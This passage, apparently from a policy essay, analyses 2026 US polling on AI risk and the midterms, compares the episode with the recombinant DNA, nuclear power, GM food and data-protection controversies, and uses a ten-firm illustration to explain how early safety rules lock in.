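| AP-NORC | 24th to 28th | 2,140 adults | 64%: AI is developing too fast |
| Quinnipiac | 24th to 27th | 1,202 adults | 77%: 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |

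The apparent rise of half in a fortnight in the last column could reflect differences between the polls rather than growing alarm. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac interviewed people on nearly the same days, yet their results differ by 13 points. Reuters/Ipsos allowed respondents to express doubt, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, which makes caution an attractive answer.

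In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed the companies down. More respondents worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33 per cent), although the danger from agents was the one in the news that month.

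AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

Reuters/Ipsos then polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57 per cent thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54 per cent thought the same of Congress. Eighty per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. More voters named AI as a threat to American workers (84 per cent) than named competition from foreign workers (74 per cent), large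 corporations (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent).

### Did September leave a mark?

It certainly raised awareness of one subject. Nobody could have followed the companies' calls for a slowdown before they made them.

Public opinion is harder to assess, because most of the alarming numbers come from questions that pollsters had just written in response to the news. Nobody knows how many Americans would have said they were concerned about human survival if Quinnipiac had asked the same question a year earlier. Answers to the few repeated questions changed little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since the series began in March. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the difference is about four, and the rise could be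 sampling error. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it described as little changed from March.

Answers to one repeated question changed more. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* that 57 per cent of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed the government using AI to choose military targets, up from 49 per cent in August 2025. But those fourteen months also included the Pentagon dispute and a war with Iran in which the military used AI to help choose targets. Either could explain the rise at least as well as Coxon's warning, which was not about weapons.

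These polls show no change in opinion after the September events that can be distinguished from the existing trend. The events may still have had an effect. A three-point change in one month, if real, would be fast for public opinion, and a poll of 1,300 people would usually miss it. But the lack of a detectable change suggests that most people who learned of the danger in September already had a poor opinion of AI.

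### Why prompted questions overstate priority

A prompted question raises the subject itself, so even someone who has not thought about AI for a week is told that it might threaten human survival and asked whether this concerns them. "Not concerned at all" sounds reckless, and only 11 per cent chose it. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" also sets a low bar, and its 73 per cent figure combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. When The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, 27 per cent said it was.

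The same thing happens when pollsters ask about priorities, and AI ranks lower the more a question forces people to choose. From 6 to 12 July, Pew Research Center asked voters an open question about which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer that at least 4 per cent of registered voters gave, and AI is not among them. AP-NORC, by contrast, let people count as many issues as they liked among the most important to their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the result, along with Gallup's figure for data centres. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports the economy's rating in the same Gallup poll.

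| What people had to do | Poll | AI | The economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one issue unprompted | Pew, July, registered voters | under 4% | 29% |
| Pick their top two issues | The Argument, May–June, registered voters | 6% | not given |
| Say whether each issue is among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | 35% | 85% |
| Rate each issue, with "extremely important" at the top | Gallup, 1–19 October, registered voters | 30%, for data-centre construction | 50% |

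The rise from under 4 to 35 per cent comes largely from the question format. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures for five issues (the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI) add up to 337 per cent, so the average person counted more than three of them among the most important. Some of the difference may be real, because Pew asked before September and AP-NORC after it. But no pollster here asked the same priority question before and after Coxon's resignation. The ranking changed less than the percentages. AI came last of those five issues in October, and last of thirteen in the poll for Bores's organisation.

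Open questions have the opposite fault, as they may understate how many votes AI affects. A voter angry about an electricity bill they blame on a data centre will probably answer "the cost of living", and a driver who fears self-driving lorries may answer "jobs". Pew would file both under the economy. Both voters would be reacting to AI as a cause of familiar problems, not as a danger in itself.

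Small differences in wording also affect poll results. In the summer, Annenberg found 61 per cent opposed to data centres in their area, and in September Quinnipiac found 72 per cent opposed to one in their community. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed them, and a quarter did. Without that option, some of that quarter would presumably have said they were opposed.

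Poll sponsors choose the questions and which answers to publicise. The headline from Bores's poll was that voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. If the question was worded that way, few respondents would have chosen the billionaires. The same poll ranked AI last of thirteen issues, which is more believable than the headline because it is an awkward result for a group that exists to campaign on AI.

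### Worry outside the United States

Not every country shares Americans' pessimism about AI. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, although worry was high in Western ones. Pew's survey of 25 countries in 2025 found that half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea.

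South Koreans' calm about AI is unlikely to come from never having heard of it, since they are among the world's most connected people and their country hosted the summit at which Google promised to publish safety reports. People probably judge AI partly by what they already think of the companies and governments in charge of it. In America, 74 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

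### The November elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but the law firm says that many factors drove the results, and polls suggest that others mattered more than AI. In Pew's July survey, 42 per cent of registered voters thought of their vote as a vote against Trump. In October, 84 per cent called the economy very important to their choice (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup's list of priorities began with the economy, health care and the war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

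Transformer judged afterwards that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Bores's defeat fits this assessment, since the advertisements against him were mostly about immigration.

A voter who did want to choose based on AI policy had little reason to prefer either party. In Pew's July survey, 51 per cent agreed with neither party on AI policy. On the eleven other subjects Pew asked about, from crime to abortion, that share was never above 33 per cent. AP-NORC found in September that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, with the rest split almost evenly between trusting Democrats, Republicans and both equally.

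The result was very different where AI was on the ballot by itself. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and most of the measures would restrict building in some way. Voters went against data centres in nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B, an American nonprofit news organisation, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

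Part of the explanation is that a ballot measure works like a prompted survey question, except that the answers have consequences. Voters don't have to care more about data centres than about health care, because they can vote on each separately. An election for Congress is closer to Pew's open question, since each voter has to weigh every concern in a single choice. A widespread but low-priority opinion can therefore win a referendum easily and have almost no effect on who represents the district.

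The measures are weaker evidence of public concern about AI safety. They reach the ballot mainly where someone plans to build and opponents have organised, so the 41 communities are not typical. Capital B reported that the opponents' reasons were utility bills, water use and air pollution, none of which concerns what the AI models might do.

### Can worry without priority change the law?

These polls may show that worry of this kind is too weak to move legislators. Companies that would have to pay for new rules will lobby and donate against them, while voters who favour the rules will vote on other issues. In early October, 86 per cent of the public favoured independent safety standards, but Congress had still not passed a law regulating AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who has spent years warning about the technology, said in coverage of the October poll that AI was not most Americans' top concern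 and should not be.

Politicians may instead respond to the priority they expect an issue to have later. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators consider both what voters want now and what inattentive voters would want if a future opponent told them about an unpopular decision. On this view, a senator who votes against safety standards in a quiet year gives a challenger material for attack ads after an accident. Jain cites abortion as a precedent. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

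Some of what happened in 2026 fits Arnold's account. Senators of both parties answered Coxon within two days, even though hardly any of their voters ranked AI as their top issue. Trump, who favours fast development, met AI executives at the White House on 29 September and announced that several companies had accepted voluntary safety principles, with no stated penalty for breaking them.

There is also evidence against it, at least for the first half of the year. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), published in April, surveyed senior congressional staff, whose job includes anticipating what voters will care about. Only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in November, while 93 per cent expected inflation and the cost of living to be. These expectations were about right. If politicians were acting by September because they expected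 voters to prioritise AI, expectations had changed within five months.

The two readings probably apply to different kinds of law. New York and California regulated companion chatbots in 2025, before a noticeable share of people named AI in any open-ended poll question about priorities, because the rules were popular and fairly cheap to follow. Public worry has so far led to bills, hearings and promises about slowing down the leading companies, which would be expensive for them.

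WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January 2027, with questions about how companies test their models before release. The firm sells advice to companies that face such inquiries, so it has some reason to play them up. If it is right, legislators elected largely because of voters' concerns about prices will investigate the kind of omission that almost nobody noticed in the Gemini case. Any law that follows will still need Trump's signature, since the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

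## What earlier technology controversies show

Nobody yet knows where public alarm about AI will lead, but four older controversies, over genetic engineering, nuclear power, genetically modified food and personal data, have run long enough for us to see what followed. In all four, specialists had argued about the risks for years before most people took notice, and officials had already written some of the rules. Only the dispute over personal data clearly combined a central character, a punishment, rival frames and an incident, if a leak counts as an incident.

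### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces, so a bacterium can carry, for example, a gene from a toad. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the first serious objection to this research back to June 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was attending a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described an experiment her group was planning. It involved SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

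By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off the two kinds of experiment that worried it most. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), everybody did so.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the public should take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter. On the last morning they approved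 a statement that most of the work could continue under safeguards, with four or five voting against. The next day a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two kinds of safeguard the guidelines set for each experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, EK2 was a strain so weakened that only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the lab, and EK3 also required researchers to test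 the weakened strain on animals. The NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding funding, but it funded most of the research.

Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that the guidelines came out the same day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about a ban on the research that would have covered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two weeks earlier, a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, had run a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", about a laboratory the university was planning. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Cambridge Day quotes his warning that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

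The council imposed a three-month moratorium, extended it by three more, and set up a review board of residents. After 75 hours of testimony, the board decided unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made most of the board's recommendations law in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted in favour. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city required laboratory technicians to sit on the committees overseeing the research. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022) would keep the NIH guidelines in force in the city if the NIH abolished them.

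Members of Congress introduced 14 bills on recombinant DNA research between mid-1976 and the end of 1978. None passed, although the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) had found near consensus that some kind of federal law was coming. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. His bill would have licensed laboratories, sent in inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

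One reason is that some experts changed their minds while legislators were still drafting bills. Scientists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* notes the irony that, as the bills advanced, some of those who had first raised the alarm became convinced the work was safe and lobbied against the strictest provisions. Universities also wanted different things from a law. Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules, then withdrew its support when an amendment softened the language, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

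Congress passed no law regulating recombinant DNA research, but Cambridge did, and towns such as Princeton, Amherst and Berkeley also passed rules. The National Library of Medicine's history is therefore wrong that no federal, state or local proposal became law. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, scientists had done millions of experiments without incident, and most kinds needed no approval. They credit rules that were strict at first but easy to loosen. Both helped organise Asilomar, so they are not disinterested, but their factual claim about safety has held up.

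Cambridge did not suffer for its caution either. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the city's biosafety ordinance, the strictest in the country, unexpectedly gave biotechnology companies a reason to settle there. Scheffler (2025) also finds in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston helped the industry operate. The industry must have benefited at least as much from being near Harvard and MIT.

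This controversy reached television and the Senate without an accident or a punishment, but it involved a mayor with a grudge, a famous university and a building that residents could picture in their neighborhood. Berg became the central figure on the scientists' side. Distillations recounts that a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he regretted speaking up. He said it had been right "in that time and place" and that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

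Five years passed between the telephone call to Berg and the Cambridge hearing, but the length of the delay depends on what counts as the controversy. Brandt's *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) shows that Americans and West Germans were already arguing in the 1960s about cloning people and breeding better humans. *The New York Times* had covered the geneticist Hermann Muller's predictions on the subject in 1957. In her account, Asilomar narrowed a wide public argument to laboratory safety, and West Germans returned intensely to the wider argument in the 1980s.

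### Nuclear power

The serious accident at the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit in 1966 is much less well known than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1956, safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that regulated nuclear power, doubted that Fermi's builders could show it would be safe. The commission initially kept their report from the public and allowed construction to start. Trade unions sued and lost in the Supreme Court. In October 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted, and few people outside Michigan heard about it.

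The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani explained the silence about the 1966 Fermi accident in a 1989 study. They examined coverage of nuclear power from 1945 to the 1980s in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and newspaper columns, and sorted it into "packages", each a frame together with the images and slogans that go with it. Until the late 1960s one package, progress, had almost no competition. Peaceful nuclear power meant economic development, and fears about the atom were about bombs. Reporters in 1966 therefore had no established story about dangerous power stations that the accident could fit.

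By the late 1970s, critics of nuclear power had several arguments against it. Those who made the "public accountability" argument blamed companies that put profit first and officials who failed to control them. Those who made the "runaway" argument said, often with grim resignation, that people had built something they could no longer control. Other critics argued that reactors cost too much or that society should choose gentler sources of energy. Supporters also gained an argument after the 1973 oil embargo, when they could present reactors as a way to avoid depending on foreign oil.

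Gamson and Modigliani saw news and public opinion as two parallel conversations, with people combining what they read with what they knew and heard from friends. They did not claim that coverage simply changed what people thought. This fits the polls on AI described earlier, in which opinion often stayed the same through months of coverage.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the government's side of the same history in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They followed several issues over 50 to 80 years, according to Baumgartner's *Agendas and Instability proposal*. They called nuclear power in the 1950s a "policy monopoly", meaning a small circle that controls an issue and keeps others out with the help of a favourable public image. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress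 supervised it.

Baumgartner and Jones counted magazine articles on nuclear power, coded their tone, and recorded which congressional committees held hearings on it. The tone turned negative around the end of the 1960s. Other committees then claimed jurisdiction over parts of the subject, and their hearings gave critics a platform and journalists more critical material. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a regulator and a research agency, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory that species change little for long periods and then evolve quickly. A policy can stay the same for decades because the people in charge share one view of it. It changes fast once outsiders who see it differently find an institution that will hear them.

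The protected circle had therefore lost its power before the accident at Three Mile Island. The film *The China Syndrome* opened on 16 March 1979, with Jane Fonda as a television reporter who witnesses a near-disaster at a nuclear power station. A physicist in the film says a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water, and its operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. Nearly half the core melted. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

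A presidential commission found that the radiation released at Three Mile Island had been slight and that the main effect on health was mental stress. But ways of interpreting the accident as something more serious already existed. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how public accountability and runaway technology became the main frames, with *Time* putting "Nuclear Nightmare" on its cover. By coincidence, *The China Syndrome* had opened less than two weeks earlier, which gave reporters an easy comparison. The film probably mattered less than the ten years of argument before it, because a film about a reactor would have looked far-fetched in 1966. The accident also lasted longer than the one at Fermi, and for days nobody could say whether a worse release was coming.

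After the Three Mile Island accident, the government tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. Utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s because electricity demand was growing more slowly and reactors were becoming more expensive, so the dates don't support the common belief that the accident ended the construction of new American reactors. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and the accident. Most plants that were already operating continued to run.

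The nuclear power controversy never really had a central figure. Three engineers resigned together from General Electric in 1976, saying that nuclear power was a danger to humanity, and testified in Congress, but few people now know their names. An accident made up for the lack of a central figure, at least once a hostile framing of nuclear power was already circulating.

### Genetically modified food

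Genetically modified food comes from crops whose DNA scientists have altered directly. Experts first argued about it in the 1980s, when ecologists and molecular biologists disagreed about releasing altered organisms outdoors. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most modified foods like any others, although several of its own scientists had objected in internal memos. A lawsuit made those memos public in 1999, after Americans had been eating the food for years.

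British shoppers at first accepted genetically modified food. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold a purée labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well because it was cheaper. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease".

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, was testing potatoes modified to make an insect-killing protein found in snowdrops. On 10 August 1998 he said on the television programme *World in Action* that rats fed the potatoes had grown less well and had weaker immune systems, and that it was unfair to use the public as guinea pigs. Two days later the institute suspended him. It took over his data, barred him from discussing the work, and did not renew his contract.

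The newspapers reported his suspension at the time, but the controversy became major news only six months later. On 12 February 1999 *The Guardian* reported that more than 20 scientists from several countries had signed a memorandum supporting him. Within days most national papers were running stories about "Frankenstein foods", and several had started campaigns. After the prime minister, Tony Blair, said he was happy to eat genetically modified food, the *Daily Mirror* pictured him as Frankenstein's monster under the headline "The Prime Monster". By the end of the year the main supermarkets had promised to remove genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

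In the backfire model's terms, the institute used two tactics against Pusztai, intimidation and devaluation, and both failed once other scientists vouched for him. That June the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the experiment and found it so badly designed and analysed that nobody should draw conclusions from it. Pusztai's supporters thought the establishment was protecting itself. The review's technical criticisms were serious whatever the reviewers' motives, and the potatoes were never on sale. The largest British controversy about food technology therefore began with a punishment and a doubtful experiment, without any known harm to consumers.

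The six-month gap weakens the suggestion from the AI cases that a punished person has to respond immediately. Pusztai could say very little for most of that time. Other people took up his case when the press was already interested in genetically modified food, and scientists at other laboratories might revive an AI researcher's old complaint in a similar way.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified products for more than five years after October 1998, although it already had a 1990 directive on releasing modified organisms and a 1997 regulation on new foods. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Under the voting rules, these five countries had enough votes to do so. Officials ended the halt in 2004, after the labelling and tracing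 rules had come into force.

European approvals had stopped four months before the British press coverage in February, so the coverage did not cause the halt. It may have helped turn the pause into a declared policy, but Britain was not one of the five countries whose governments declared it, and Blair's government supported the technology.

The United States took a different course with largely the same crops. In September 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products. The controversy faded within months, even though it involved familiar brands and an obvious breach of the rules. Farmers planted modified seed on 54 per cent of American soybean land that year and on more than 90 per cent eight years later.

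BSE is the usual explanation for the difference between European and American reactions to genetically modified food, since it taught Europeans to distrust officials who call food safe. The approval systems differed as well. A few European governments could block approvals by withholding their votes, while America required hardly any approval for modified food. Retailers also mattered, because a handful of supermarket chains dominated British food shopping and each feared losing customers to the others. With only two places to compare and at least three differences between them, it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

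Some Americans objected to engineered food, including distinguished chefs, but chefs have less power than supermarkets. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that these chefs accepted new varieties from conventional breeding, whose genetic changes were less predictable.

### Personal data

European regulators had complained for years that American companies did not protect Europeans' data properly. Under an agreement called Safe Harbour, firms could move data to the United States if they promised to respect certain principles. According to Eurozine's *On data protection*, the regulators criticised the agreement in 2002 and 2004, but nobody corrected it.

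In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace rules from 1995. Companies would need explicit consent to collect personal data, and regulators could fine them up to 2 per cent of their worldwide income. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes the lobbying that followed. Facebook's and Microsoft's teams in Brussels included a former member of the European Parliament and a former ambassador, and the committee in charge received more than 3,000 amendments. On 29 May 2013 Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member steering the bill through Parliament, said that all they were doing was "to water down existing law".

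A week later newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies. Snowden revealed his identity within days, and the American government charged him with espionage offences. He had planned the releases with journalists to keep the subject in the news for months.

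Rossi counted articles about internet privacy or the regulation in leading newspapers from Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain, and found that the revelations tripled the coverage. The Parliament's committee approved a stronger text that autumn with one vote against, and in March 2014 the whole Parliament passed it with 621 votes in favour. Rossi treats this as a test of Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. It is a good test because the same companies were lobbying the same politicians over the same bill before and after it became prominent.

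Snowden's leaks exposed government surveillance, while the GDPR mainly covers companies and does not apply to national security agencies. John Higgins, who led the technology industry's lobby group DigitalEurope, complained that the European justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, was confusing the two issues. He had a point, but the leaked documents did show that the spies got much of their material from companies. The Benton Institute's *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone* describes how a complicated and apparently boring policy became a story about American spying.

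Rossi's claim that Snowden "saved" the regulation goes further than his evidence, which stops in March 2014. National governments still had to agree, which took until December 2015. *Explaining the Emergence of European Data Protection Norms* gives most of the credit to EU institutions that had been extending their role for decades, and treats the leaks as an outside shock. EDRi's *The four year battle for the protection of your data* (2018), a campaigner's account, credits both Albrecht's determination and Snowden. The final maximum fine was 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, twice the original proposal, so the companies did not regain the position they had held in May 2013. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015.

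The Cambridge Analytica scandal came too late to change the text of the General Data Protection Regulation. The EU had adopted the regulation almost two years earlier, and companies had to comply from 25 May 2018. On 17 March 2018 *The Observer* and *The New York Times* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy. The firm had used data from the Facebook profiles of up to 87 million people. Most of them had never agreed to this and were included only because a friend had taken a personality quiz.

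*The Guardian* reported the core of the Cambridge Analytica story in December 2015, in an article about Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, but it drew little attention. By 2018 a former insider, Christopher Wylie, was talking to reporters and had documents, and readers knew that the consultancy had worked for Donald Trump, who had unexpectedly won. Facebook also suspended Wylie's account, which gave reporters another event to cover.

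Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, testified to Congress in April and answered questions at the European Parliament three days before the regulation took effect. The scandal gave Europeans a reason to care about a law that the EU had already passed. The United States had no general privacy law, and Congress held hearings without passing one. California passed a privacy act that June, but only after a property developer had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot.

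### How much four cases can show

We can compare these four controversies because they became famous, so they cannot show how often punishing a specialist makes a dispute famous. Punishment mattered in two of them, Pusztai's and Snowden's. If employers and governments punished 200 people over the same decades for speaking about risky technologies, and only these two cases broke through, the rate would be 1 per cent. Nobody has made that count, and it would be difficult because controversies that stayed among specialists left few newspaper articles.

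Some technology controversies faded or never reached most of the public. In 2001 the European Parliament investigated Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting communications. It adopted its report on 5 September, six days before the attacks on New York and Washington, and the subject disappeared from public debate. A few years later British officials worried that nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, would become the next "Frankenstein food". Campaigners had demanded a moratorium, and the government commissioned a careful report from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Most of the public never noticed the issue, and no major controversy followed.

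Comparing similar cases gives somewhat better evidence than counting features. The Fermi and Three Mile Island nuclear accidents were both partial meltdowns, the Cambridge Analytica story was reported twice, and genetically modified crops reached Britain and America within a few years of each other. In each pair, the public was more receptive in the case that drew wide attention, but the cases also differed in other ways, such as the length of the accident or the presence of a whistleblower.

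The dates are also debatable. The table uses the first clear objection by specialists and the event after which general news coverage surged. Dating the experts' dispute earlier lengthens any delay, as Brandt's work on the 1960s shows, and a controversy that lasts for decades will eventually include a named victim or an angry official.

| | Recombinant DNA (US) | Nuclear power (US) | Modified food (Britain and EU) | Personal data (EU) |
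|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dispute among experts | 1971, over Berg's planned experiment | 1956, over the Fermi reactor | 1980s, over outdoor releases | 2002, over Safe Harbour |
| Event that brought the public in | Cambridge hearing, June 1976 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Pusztai's interview, August 1998, and the press storm of February 1999 | Snowden's leaks, June 2013 |
| Delay | 5 years | 23 years, with opposition growing from about 1970 | at least 10 years | 11 years |
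| Norms already in place | interim NIH rules from 1975, with full guidelines issued the same day | federal licensing, with about 70 reactors running | 1990 directive and 1997 regulation | 1995 directive, with its replacement under negotiation |
| Outcome | local laws, no federal law, guidelines relaxed from 1978 | stricter safety rules; orders had already collapsed | no approvals from 1998 to 2004, then labelling rules | stronger regulation, adopted in 2016, before Cambridge Analytica |
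| Central character | Vellucci, Berg | none | Pusztai | Snowden, later Wylie and Zuckerberg |
| Punishment | none | none of importance | suspension | criminal charges |
| Rival framing | progress or "Frankenstein" | progress or runaway technology | safe food or guinea pigs | security or privacy |
| Incident | none | partial meltdown | none | leak of secret documents |

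## What late attention does to safety norms

In each of those four older controversies, officials or specialists had written rules before most people took an interest. The same happened with AI. By the time Coxon resigned in September 2026, the leading companies had been publishing safety policies for up to three years, and legislators had turned parts of them into law. Delayed salience is public attention that arrives after people have made the main decisions. How much that attention can change depends on how hard the decisions are to reverse.

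### Why early choices are hard to reverse

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and recommended choosing technologies and policies that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

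The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how a choice can become entrenched without anybody defending it. In his model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Some prefer the first and some the second, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which Arthur called increasing returns. If several early customers happen to favour one technology, its lead may grow until every later customer chooses it, including those who would have preferred the other. This is called lock-in, and it can happen even when the other technology is better.

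The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David used in 1985 to make a similar argument. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster, and that Dvorak himself had been involved in some of the tests. It is often hard to tell whether people keep an old rule because they are stuck with it or because nobody has found a better one.

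In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets. Arthur had named four causes of lock-in: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and people's habit of backing whatever they expect to win. Pierson accepted these and added several from politics. Voters have no prices or profits by which to judge whether a rule is failing, and groups that gain power from a rule can use it to defend the rule. Lawmakers also often make laws hard to repeal on purpose. As a result, he argued, a small early event can matter more than a large later one.

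### An illustration with ten firms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten AI firms must each choose between a weak safety rule and a strict one. The weak rule is worth 5 points to a firm, and the strict rule is worth 4 because it costs more to follow. Each rule is worth 1 point more for every other firm that follows it, since the firms can share auditors, hire staff who know the rule, and show regulators a document they recognise. Public pressure adds 4 points to the strict rule.

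| When the pressure comes | Weak rule | Strict rule | The firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, when two other firms follow the weak rule | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | strict |
| Late, when the nine others follow the weak rule | 5 + 9 = 14 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | weak |
| Late, but all ten firms must decide together | 5 + 9 = 14 | 4 + 9 + 4 = 17 | strict |

The pressure is the same whether it comes early or late. If it comes early, the third firm picks the strict rule and the next seven follow. Even if the pressure then disappears, a firm on the strict rule will stay there, because staying is worth 11 points and switching back only 7. If it comes late, the pressure on any single firm would have to exceed 10 points to make that firm switch.

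In the last row, each firm would be better off if all ten moved together, but none will move first. A law can solve that problem, but a boycott or a bad headline cannot. The example assumes, though, that the firms are equals and that following a rule means the same thing for all of them. A very large customer could change the result by itself.

### How one company's policy became law

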